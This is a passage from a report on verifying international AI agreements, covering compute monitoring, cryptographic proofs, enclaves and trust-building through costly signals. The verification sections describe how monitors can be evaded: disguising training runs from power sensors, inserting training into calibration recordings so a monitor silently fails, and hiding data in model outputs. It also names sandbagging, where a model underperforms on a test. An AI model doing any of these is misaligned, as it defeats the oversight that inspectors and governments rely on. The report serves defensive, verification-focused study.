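Power use offers separate evidence of what a chip is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, an AI chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. Training leaves a recognisable pattern because the chip periodically stops calculating how the weights should change in order to update them. The researchers' software distinguished training from ordinary model use and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models not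 in its training examples.

The researchers then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth, which mixed small updates into ordinary use. Adding a rule that looked for the moment of updating raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. Even a cheater who escaped detection would train more slowly, because the disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%.

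Inspectors cannot anticipate every disguise, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, records only permitted work and treats everything else as suspicious. On one H200, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If every chip in the example had its own sensor and gave false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face more than 2,000 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

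The method is also vulnerable while inspectors are recording the permitted work. Kimpson found that inserting about 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level could make the monitor completely miss one form of hidden training. The monitor gave no warning that it had stopped working. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chip during this stage, which means more access. The experiment used a very small model and did not test an opponent who adjusted the disguise after studying the monitor.

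A power meter for a whole data centre would need far less equipment than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines this option, but it uses simulated power data instead of measurements from a real site.

Inspectors can also monitor or restrict the network, because chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group would have fast connections, but links outside the group would be just fast enough to carry text to and from users. The groups could still run models but could not efficiently join a large training run. Operators could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

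### Testing the record against the declaration

After receiving the hashes, the inspectors choose part of the run at random. The developer loads the code, the data and the snapshot from the start of that part into a computer that both sides trust. The computer checks the files against their hashes, repeats the work and compares the result with the next snapshot. A mismatch may mean that the developer trained a different model, used different data or did extra work.

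A developer may have done nothing wrong if an inspector repeats its calculation and gets a slightly different result. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input on different chips. Tiny rounding differences can build up. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs matched the original word for word. *OVIG* (2026) reports that exact repetition is difficult in training systems built for speed. Inspectors can accept small differences, but a developer could then cheat within that margin. They can also require settings that make results exactly repeatable, which may slow the developer down.

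A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a shared computer. It is a mathematical method for proving a statement about secret information without revealing that information. The developer does the calculation on its own machines and produces a proof that the inspectors can check without seeing the weights.

Proving every step of training can take too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image-recognition network. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years if done one after another. *zkLLMPoT* therefore has the developer prove a test result for the finished model instead. The developer first commits to a fixed set of weights. The auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what the model scored. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer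 can't tune the model to the questions.

For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Such a proof cannot show how much compute the developer used or which data it trained on. Proofs for larger models are still slow. *Seal, Then Sample* reports 13.9 hours of work to prove one response from a model with 70 billion weights, after 5.4 hours of preparation, and 46 seconds to check the proof. Most of the proving time went on calculating the response in a form suitable for the proof. The system divided the work into 163 pieces and proved only five of them.

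### How many records to check

Sampling works because a cheater does not know which records the inspectors will choose. Suppose each record in the example covers one hour's work by a group of 100 chips. The run then produces 480,000 records. If 1% of them are false, the chance that a randomly chosen record is honest is 0.99, and the chance that 300 are all honest is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore pick at least one false record with probability

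1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If 1% of the records were false, they could hide 200 chips working secretly for all 100 days. A trusted cluster of 100 chips would need about twelve and a half days to repeat 300 records, if the developer had saved the data that each group received from the others.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors need about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. They may not need a chance that high, since the earlier worked example required only 14% for a small prize and 69% for a large one. If 1% of records were false, reaching those levels would take about 15 and 117 checks in each period.

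The calculation assumes that every chip appears in the records. If the developer has another 5,000 chips in a secret building, checking every record from the declared site will not reveal them. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors choose each record independently. Suppose they instead check 300 records by choosing three days at random and taking 100 records from each. If all the false records fall on 1% of days, they have only about a 3% chance of choosing one of those days.

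The checks must also be reliable. If each check recognises a false record only half the time, the 95% falls to 78%. If one honest record in a thousand fails because of rounding differences, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false accusation.

### Releasing only an answer

The computer that tests the records briefly holds the developer's most valuable secrets. One way to protect them is a secure enclave, a part of the processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Both sides first examine and approve a test program. The developer then supplies its files and the inspectors supply their tests, both encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only for that program. Finally, the chip issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran and what result it gave.

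Chip companies already sell versions of this technology. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used it for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Baker and colleagues still expect that attackers could break into current enclaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves need more research before regulators can rely on them for AI. It repeats an earlier finding that the protection did not cover several AI chips at once, though Nvidia had suggested adding this to its next generation of chips.

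Two governments might prefer a small data centre that both guard and that takes in files but releases only answers. An answer with three possible values carries less than 1.6 bits of information, so 300 answers carry about 60 bytes, while the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte. The inspectors could not smuggle out a model this way, but they could learn a valuable fact if they could ask any question. For example, they could run a test designed to fail whenever the developer uses a particular training technique.

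The developer will therefore want to inspect the tests, while the inspectors will want to hide them so that the developer can't prepare for them. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer approves strict limits on what any test can do, such as allowing it to run the model but not read individual weights. The inspectors can then keep the tests themselves secret.

The parties also need rules for unclear results. Baker and colleagues propose asking for an explanation first, then opening a focused investigation, and only later demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary pause. If inspectors could demand unlimited access after any mismatch, an ordinary rounding error might expose everything the barrier protects.

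### Trusting the equipment

Inspectors will worry that a checking device supplied by the developer always gives a favourable answer, while the developer will worry that one supplied by the inspectors contains a transmitter. The two sides can reduce these fears by designing the device together, keeping it simple and letting engineers from both sides examine the plans and parts.

They can also make several copies and choose at random which to use. Suppose one side builds 20 devices. The other takes 10 away to dismantle and picks one of the remaining 10 for the inspection. If the builder has altered a single device, it has a 50% chance of being dismantled and only a 5% chance of being used. Altering more devices does not help, because the other side becomes more likely to dismantle one. The other side must make its selection before the inspection, since the developer won't let anyone remove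 a device that has handled its secrets.

Random selection protects the parties only if dismantling a device would expose the alteration, and for advanced chips it might not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and others which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable opponent. An attacker could make changes during manufacturing that nobody can repair later.

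Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that does not require the two sides to trust the same processor. All data entering or leaving the data centre would pass through the gateway, and a device the inspectors trust would hash it. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without electronics, would give the developer a copy of everything this device sends out. The developer could then confirm that only correct hashes were leaving.

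The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic where someone could hide a message. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could use them to send a message. Each side therefore picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal and combine the numbers, so neither side can control the result.

Engineers already use many of the parts, but nobody has yet tested the whole gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not directly show that no secret work had taken place. It would also be useless if the developer had another way to send data out, so inspectors would still have to check the building.

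### Six layers, more access or more time

Since every tool has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should cover the whole problem, from false declarations to hidden data centres, because a cheater will look for the weakest point. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. But some failures would be related. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

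Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access. Inspectors can count chips in person if the chips cannot securely report their locations, and both sides can guard a data centre together if enclaves are too easy to break into. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to start very soon, although most of the technologies in the report require years of research. One of the most promising is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

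This conclusion depends on strong political will. It suits governments that fear AI more than they fear foreign inspectors. For governments that fear inspectors more, replacing technology with access worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover. On these assumptions, which make verification harder, they conclude that governments cannot verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. This would require specialised checking hardware in data centres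 and a separate data centre that both sides had verified. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify, since weapons move around and their owners want to keep them secret.

The difference between the two forecasts comes mainly from how much access each expects governments to grant. The three reports agree that verification is possible in principle, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, also contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues. None of the reports tested a complete system against a determined state. The experiments published since then cover separate parts of one:

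| Tool | Stage in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Ready to use | Permission for extensive access |
| Satellite images, customs and payment records | In use for other purposes | A reliable way to find small sites |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | In use in other fields | Evidence that staff would dare to speak |
| Chip-location checks | Simple method, but chips need better protection | Keys that a state cannot extract |
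| Secure enclaves | On sale and tried in a pilot | Protection against state attackers |
| Power sensors on chips | Laboratory prototypes | Tests on large clusters |
| Signed training records | Prototype for models of up to 2 billion weights | A recorder that rivals would trust |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of test results | Prototypes | Speed for the largest models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of whole training runs | Impractical for large models | A far cheaper method |
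| Traffic gateway | Design by Cankaya and colleagues | A working device and attempts to defeat it |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | Proposal, with an estimate of under two years by Scher and Thiergart | Manufacture and installation |
| Data centre that both sides have verified | Proposal | Agreement on a site, design and guards |

### What is harder to verify than a training run

Using a model is harder to verify than training it, because a finished model can run in many places and on far fewer chips. Baker and colleagues focus on work that occupies thousands of chips for months, though they accept that small-scale use of a model might also be dangerous. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in closely monitored data centres with very strong security. This could work only for models whose weights have not already leaked or been published.

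A closely monitored data centre still has to send answers to its users, and its operator could hide information in the wording of those answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if inspectors accept small differences when they repeat a calculation, each token (a word or part of a word) could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the operator controls every answer. Making the outputs exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

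If developers can split a training run across sites with 5,000 chips each, inspectors who visit only the largest data centres will miss it. Lowering the size threshold for inspection brings in more universities and ordinary businesses, making inspections more expensive and more intrusive. The threshold would also have to keep falling as training became more efficient, so Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They see it as a way to monitor the most advanced models so that governments can prepare defences before others can build equivalent ones.

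The quality of safety tests may be the hardest thing to verify. An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can establish that a particular model got a particular score, but not that a model with that score is safe. MIRI notes that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, among the unsolved problems. An information barrier can make such problems harder to notice, because inspectors who see only a pass or a fail cannot check the answers for signs that the test went wrong. A pass is informative for a warhead because physicists know how to recognise plutonium, but researchers have no equally reliable way to recognise a dangerous model.

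## Building trust through small, costly first steps

Before two rivals open their data centres to each other, each may want better evidence of what the other intends. Reassurance means raising another party's trust through costly signals, which are acts that a hostile party would lose too much by imitating. A promise is weak evidence because a hostile party can make it as easily as a benign one. A real concession is better evidence, but it exposes a benign party to exploitation. Offensive realists therefore doubt that any concession can be convincing without being too dangerous to make.

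In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that small, costly concessions can build trust, provided trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The parties can start with something less important than the agreement they eventually want and see how the other responds.

### Two rounds with different stakes

Kydd's model has two rounds. In each, both parties simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each party knows its own type but can only assign a probability to the other's, and it sees the other's first move before making its second. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, so if α is 0.5, the first round is worth half as much. For AI, the first round might be a joint test of monitoring equipment and the second an agreement to limit training runs.

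Yoder and Haynes describe four equilibria of this game, which are patterns of behaviour where neither party can do better by changing only its own moves. In a "pooling" equilibrium both types act alike in the first round, and in a "separating" equilibrium they act differently.

| Equilibrium | Conditions | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative pooling | High trust, low first-round stakes | Both types cooperate | Benign types cooperate, hostile types defect |
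| Mixed strategy | Low trust, low stakes | Benign types cooperate, hostile types sometimes do | Benign types sometimes cooperate, hostile types defect |
| Separating | Intermediate stakes | Benign types cooperate, hostile types defect | Benign types cooperate with those who cooperated before |
| Competitive pooling | Low trust, high stakes | Both types defect | Both types defect |

When the first-round stakes are low, a hostile party has a reason to behave well, because it can win the other's confidence while giving up little and betray it later. If trust is high, benign parties go on to cooperate even though they have learned nothing from the first round. If trust is low, they respond to a friendly first move only some of the time. When the stakes are very high and trust is low, even benign parties are afraid to cooperate. The first move reveals whether a party is hostile or benign when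 the stakes are high enough that a hostile party would betray the other immediately, but low enough that a benign party would still risk cooperating.

It is also always possible that both parties defect in both rounds, since a party that expects the other to defect will defect too. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting this outcome aside as unrealistic for parties that trust each other enough to do better.

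### How costly the first step must be

Yoder and Haynes's payoffs are enough to work out which values of α separate the types. The derivation here is this report's own. As in the earlier tables, a benign type gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for exploiting the other in the second round, a hostile type gets 1 and 2 respectively, and either gets −1 if the other exploits it and 0 if both defect. Let t be each party's initial trust, and suppose that benign types cooperate in the first round and hostile types do not.

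A hostile type that defects in the first round exploits a benign counterpart with probability t, but gives itself away and gets nothing afterwards. Its expected payoff is 2αt. If it poses as benign instead, it gets α in the first round from a benign counterpart and loses α to a hostile one, then exploits the benign one's confidence in the second round:

α(2t − 1) + 2t

Defecting at once is at least as good when α ≥ 2t. Below that level, the first round is cheap enough to fake.

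A benign type that cooperates gets 2α and then 2 from a benign counterpart, and loses α to a hostile one, so its expected payoff is

α(3t − 1) + 2t

If it defects, it gets α from a benign counterpart, which then takes it for a hostile type and defects in the second round. Its expected payoff is αt. Cooperating is at least as good when α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t. For trust below one half, the types therefore separate when

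2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

| Trust (t) | Lowest α | Highest α | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The window's width is 4t² / (1 − 2t), so it stays open whenever there is any trust (t) at all, but it narrows quickly as trust falls. Halving trust from 0.2 to 0.1 removes about four fifths of it. At 0.05, the parties would have to judge the value of the first step to within about a tenth, and governments can rarely measure the stakes of a negotiation that precisely.

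The first step also has to be larger than the word "small" suggests. With trust at 0.2, the step must put at least 40% of the value of the final agreement at stake. Suppose α is 0.5. A benign party that cooperates expects its rival to exploit it four times in five, and it loses 0.5 each time. The other time, it gains 1 in the first round and 2 in the second. It cooperates because this averages 0.2, compared with 0.1 from defecting.

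Parties may also trust each other to different degrees. If A's trust in B is 0.1 and B's trust in A is 0.2, no single α works for both, because A can risk at most 0.25 and B must stake at least 0.40 for its cooperation to be informative. They would need a first step in which the more trusting party has more to lose. Yoder and Haynes note that Kydd's main conclusions still hold when trust is unequal. But negotiators usually look for equal concessions, which might fail here.

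The guarantee that a window exists also depends on the payoffs. Suppose exploiting the other party were worth 5 to a hostile type instead of 2, with the first-round payoff scaled in the same way. At trust of 0.2, the window shrinks to between 0.63 and 0.67, and at 0.1 it disappears. A hostile type would then accept almost any first-round loss to keep its chance of the larger prize, which breaks Kydd's condition that the trustworthy party must be the one more willing to take risks. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar result with a model of people who help others to win their trust. An honest signal must involve a larger sacrifice when the sender has more to gain from betrayal. A government that expects a hidden lead in AI to become permanent has much to gain from betrayal, so its small gestures should not persuade others.

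### The model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Across 18 sessions, they played the two-round game in random pairs, 24 to 43 times per session, producing 8,046 observations. Players knew their own type and the chance that their counterpart was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those of the second round.

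In the second round, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting the other player, $0.33 if both defected and nothing if the other player exploited them. A hostile player earned $0.67 for mutual cooperation and $1 for exploiting the other player, with the other amounts unchanged. These payoffs are a rescaled version of those in the derivation, so the same window applies. Between the rounds, players saw their counterpart's first-round move, guessed whether the counterpart was benign or hostile for a $0.50 prize, and stated how sure they were.

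The model predicted that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. They did so much less often:

| Benign pairs cooperating in the second round | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All levels of trust together | Always, in 14 of 18 conditions | Just over 40% at best, with α at 0.6 |
| Trust of two thirds | Always | 54% at best, with α at 1 |
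| Trust of one third, α between 0.4 and 1 | Always, with α at 0.8 or 1 | 20% to 40% |

Even so, the stakes had the effect Kydd predicted. Benign pairs cooperated most when the first round had intermediate stakes. Hostile players cooperated much less as α rose from 0.2 to 0.4, whereas benign players' cooperation held steady up to 0.6 and then fell. As a result, benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes but nearly 85% at the highest. Players noticed the difference, and their trust rose more after a costlier signal.

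In the experiment, benign players who started with low trust were less willing to take the first step and less likely to end up cooperating. This effect was much larger than it should have been if, as Kydd had claimed, benign states can find a suitable signal however little they trust each other at first. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that part of the effect arises because the window narrows when trust is low. But with trust at one third, most benign pairs still failed to cooperate at stakes of 0.8 and 1, which lie well inside the window.

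Many players seem to have assumed the worst about their counterparts. When cooperating in the first round was the better choice for benign players, even allowing for how people actually played, 43.4% of them defected. With trust at two thirds and α at 0.6, cooperating would have earned them $0.91 on average, compared with $0.65 for defecting. The defectors also learned less from seeing their counterpart cooperate: their trust rose by 0.189, compared with 0.254 among those who had cooperated. They guessed the counterpart's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators.

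A good share of the players behaved as offensive realism says states must, which gives the theory some support. But the rules of the game did not force them to, since other players in the same position took the risk and earned more. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking comes from some people's dispositions rather than from the situation. It can still spread to other players. If half of all benign players defect out of fear, a player whose counterpart is benign with probability two thirds has only a one-in-three chance of meeting cooperation, so caution starts to make sense.

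Officials might do better than undergraduates because they have more experience of such dealings, and Yoder and Haynes accept that officials' rates of cooperation might therefore come closer to the prediction. But officials might also do worse, because governments argue about the chance that their counterpart is benign, while the students knew it exactly. Governments also have more to lose from a wrong guess than the dollar or two the students lost.

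### Announced concessions

In 1962, long before Kydd's model, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for sides that deeply distrust each other, called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it will make a series of small concessions, explains why, and invites the other to respond in kind, but does not make the concessions conditional on a response. It then carries out each step on schedule, in a form the other side can check. The steps grow if the other side reciprocates. Throughout, the first side keeps enough strength to defend itself, and it answers any attempt to take advantage with a limited response before returning to the plan.

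Over the next two decades, psychologists including Svenn Lindskold tested parts of the plan, mostly by having students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a partner whose moves the experimenter had programmed. Players tended to cooperate more with a partner who announced a cooperative move and then made it than with one who cooperated without explanation. They tended to exploit a partner who cooperated no matter what they did.

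These experiments are better evidence about how to obtain cooperation than about how to recognise a benign type. The students were playing a prisoner's dilemma, so they all had the payoffs of hostile types, and they cooperated because they gained from continuing the exchange. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* shows why the two aims can conflict. If a government reliably rewards every friendly act, a hostile rival will act friendly to collect the reward, so its friendly acts reveal little. If the government rewards less, friendly acts become more informative, but it loses the cooperation that a hostile rival would have offered in the meantime. Under GRIT, the first concession is therefore better evidence about the side that makes it than the reply is about the other side.

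Osgood wanted the steps to be public. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) find that public steps can backfire. In their model, members of two groups meet generation after generation, and each remembers only one, possibly mistaken, impression of the last encounter. The older member can send the younger one a costly private reassurance. As in Kydd's model, this works only when the cost is neither too low nor too high. Private messages make conflict less likely to start but do not shorten it once it has begun.

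Even a small chance that a message leaks can help or harm reconciliation. A public success can convince later generations and make peace last, while a public failure can convince them that reconciliation is hopeless. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore favour public pledges only where audiences would rally behind a single success, and private channels elsewhere. Many politicians in Washington and Beijing would quickly publicise a rebuff, which is a reason to try a first AI concession privately and announce it after the other side has responded.

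### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main historical case is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. When he came to power in 1985, American leaders could not tell whether he wanted a different relationship or only a pause in the arms race. In Kydd's reading, Gorbachev won their trust only when his concessions became costly, as with the withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. A Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would not have given up the armies he needed to do it.

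Smaller concessions had less effect. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, pointing out that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and so was giving up little. Moscow conceded more in the INF Treaty of 1987, which required it to destroy about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. The treaty's inspections did not remove all the risk, and Wheeler, Baker and Considine, in *Trust or verification?*, treat the making of the treaty as a case of leaders accepting vulnerability. In December 1988 Gorbachev went further and announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops without waiting for a treaty.

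This sequence fits the theory, but it has other possible explanations. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and Gorbachev might have withdrawn troops to save money, whatever he felt about the West. The concessions would then be weaker evidence of good intentions, though they would still reduce the danger. Reassurance can also take a long time. Gorbachev spent more than three years on it and made his largest concessions near the end. Leading AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

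### Reform at home

A government that is afraid to make even a small concession to a rival may still be able to reassure it through domestic policy. Between 1985 and 1987, Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile, eased the limits on Jewish emigration and allowed more open debate. Western trust in him grew, although none of these measures limited weapons. Political scientists have recently extended the two-round model to cover domestic policies like these.

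A domestic reform can signal a government's intentions to a rival under two conditions. The government's goals at home must be related to its goals abroad, so that a hostile government would dislike the reform. What the government loses by reforming must also depend little on what the rival does next. Cutting its army would leave a state badly exposed if the rival attacked, but freeing dissidents does not make it easier to invade. A government can therefore make a dramatic reform at home even when it trusts its rival so little that it could risk only a tiny concession abroad.

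In the earlier derivation, a hostile type gains 2t by posing as benign, where t is the level of trust. A reform is therefore convincing if a hostile type would lose at least that much by making it. With trust at 0.1, a loss of 0.2 is enough. A benign government that wants the reform for its own sake loses nothing by making it, so it can go as far as it likes. One side can even move first without expecting the other to respond soon.

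A reform need not be liberal to build trust. In 1958 the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser cracked down on his country's Communists, and American officials who had compared him to Hitler a few months earlier began to repair relations. They cared whether his aims were compatible with theirs, and they took the crackdown as evidence that they were.

Rivals can easily misread what a domestic law signals about a government's intentions. Suppose China or the United States passed a law that required its laboratories to declare large training runs, admit independent inspectors and protect staff who report violations. A government planning a secret race would find this law inconvenient, because it would create records and witnesses. But the same government might welcome a law that gave officials control of the laboratories and kept the records secret. A rival would learn more from a law that let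 courts, journalists or outside researchers discover what the state itself was doing.

### Two nuclear explosions measured together

A first step can also test whether the methods for a later agreement work. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not ratified it. American officials suspected Soviet violations, and the two governments disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Soviet Union preferred to calculate its size from seismic waves recorded far away, while the United States wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. How fast the shock wave crushes the cable shows how powerful the explosion was. The cable method is more direct, but it requires foreign technicians at the test site.

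In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions. The first took place in Nevada in August, and the second in September at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Specialists used both methods and compared the results. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

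Each side gave up some secrecy in the experiment by letting a rival's scientists bring instruments to one of its most secret places. Both sides also learned more about how far they could rely on each method, which would have been useful even if neither had changed its opinion of the other's motives. A hostile side would have had an extra reason to refuse, because agreed measurements would make later cheating harder to deny.

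Its success is weaker evidence about parties that deeply distrust each other. By August 1988 Reagan and Gorbachev had already signed the INF Treaty, and Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan. The explosions were also staged, so they could show that the instruments worked but not that either country had obeyed the limit in the past.

### Possible first steps in AI

A proposed first step in AI can be judged by asking what it would cost a party that secretly planned to exploit the others. Nobody has measured these costs, so the order below is a judgement, from the cheapest step to the most expensive:

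| First step | What a hostile type would lose | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles and definitions | Almost nothing, if nobody can check compliance | Finding out what each side means |
| Incident hotline | Little, since it also wants to avoid accidents | Preventing misunderstandings |
| Expert exchange on verification | Some time and knowledge, perhaps outweighed by what it learns | Preparing methods and people |
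| Visits to sites the host chooses | Some secrecy | Setting a precedent for access |
| Joint measurement of a training run | Secrecy about a working cluster, and excuses for later cheating | Testing methods and intentions |
| Domestic law that exposes the state's own AI work | Much of its ability to race in secret | Lasting evidence of intentions |
| Halting a major run or submitting many chips to continuous monitoring | Part of its lead | Strong evidence, but dangerous when trust is low |

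Most current proposals belong near the top. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit red lines, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other parts of either field. But a hostile party also wants to avoid an accidental nuclear war, so its agreement to such rules would be little evidence of whether it would cheat on a limit on training runs.

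Letting a rival visit sensitive sites is a somewhat bigger concession. According to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, American and Chinese officials have talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear facilities, an idea the Chinese side raised first. Paul Dean, a former US arms control official, called such visits "an extremely valuable confidence-building measure". But China still refuses to discuss limits on its growing arsenal. A state can show visitors its laboratories and continue to build warheads, so an invitation is at best weak evidence that it will accept limits. AI companies and governments could offer similar tours of their data centres, but these would have the same drawback.

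Panda and McKeon propose an expert verification exchange as part of their case that specialists in AI and in nuclear weapons need to talk to each other more. Related unofficial contacts already exist. GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026) describes a December 2025 meeting in Vienna where non-governmental experts from both countries discussed how they might work together on AI and nuclear energy. An exchange between American and Chinese verification specialists would rank low as a signal of good intentions, because a hostile party would give up little by joining and might even join to learn how its rival planned to catch cheats.

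Panda and McKeon urge technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, because governments would still have to turn good methods into a diplomatic agreement and lasting institutions. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly recommends starting with an incomplete system whose powers and precedents would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. If specialists had already agreed on what counts as a training run and which measurements they would accept, they could save months once governments were ready to act.

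An AI version of the 1988 experiment would be a more convincing signal. Each country could host one training run of an agreed size, declare it in advance and let the other side measure it with power sensors, network monitors and hashes of the training files. Both teams would compare their estimates with the declaration. To protect their secrets, the hosts could use older chips and a model of no commercial value. This would make the step safer but easier to fake, so they would have to leave something at risk, such as access to a cluster they also use for serious work. The smaller demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, described in Lawfare, tested only the method, because those three had little reason to deceive each other.

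Such work would need money and official permission before it could begin. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The developers gave up little by making this request, so offering one of their own clusters for the first trial would be stronger evidence of their intentions.

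Yoder and Haynes's experiment gives a rough idea of how much the stakes of a first step could matter. If half of the players were benign, a cooperative move at the highest stakes was nearly six times as likely to come from a benign player as from a hostile one. At the lowest stakes, it was less than one and a half times as likely. A party that began with trust of 0.2 would finish at about 0.59 after seeing the high-stakes move and at no more than 0.27 after the low-stakes one. Only the first figure is above the 0.5 needed to cooperate in the stag hunt. Repeating the low-stakes move would not help much, because a hostile party that can sign one declaration of principles at little loss to itself can sign five.

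## Reciprocity in repeated dealings

Two hostile parties can cooperate for years without ever trusting each other. Each must expect the other to stop cooperating if it discovers cheating, and must care enough about losing that cooperation. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity. A first step that requires sacrifice helps by revealing a party's motives, but reciprocity gives even a party with bad motives a reason to comply. It also needs no court, because each party can punish cheating by ending its own cooperation.

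### How long cheating can stay hidden

The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the same two parties. In each period, a party gets 5 if it alone defects (T, for temptation), 3 if both cooperate (R, for reward), 1 if both defect (P, for punishment) and 0 if only the other defects (S, for the sucker's payoff). As in the inspection model, δ is the weight a party gives to the next period compared with this one. It is lower if the party is impatient or if the dealings might end. If there is a 95% chance of another period and the party values next period's gains at 98% of today's, δ is about 0.93.

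Suppose that each party cooperates until it finds that the other has cheated, then defects for good, and that finding out takes L periods. A party that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every period, which is worth R / (1 − δ) in total. A cheater gets 5 for L periods and 1 in every period after that:

[T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L] / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

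| Periods before discovery (L) | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Average length of dealings, if δ is only the chance of another period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 periods |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 periods |
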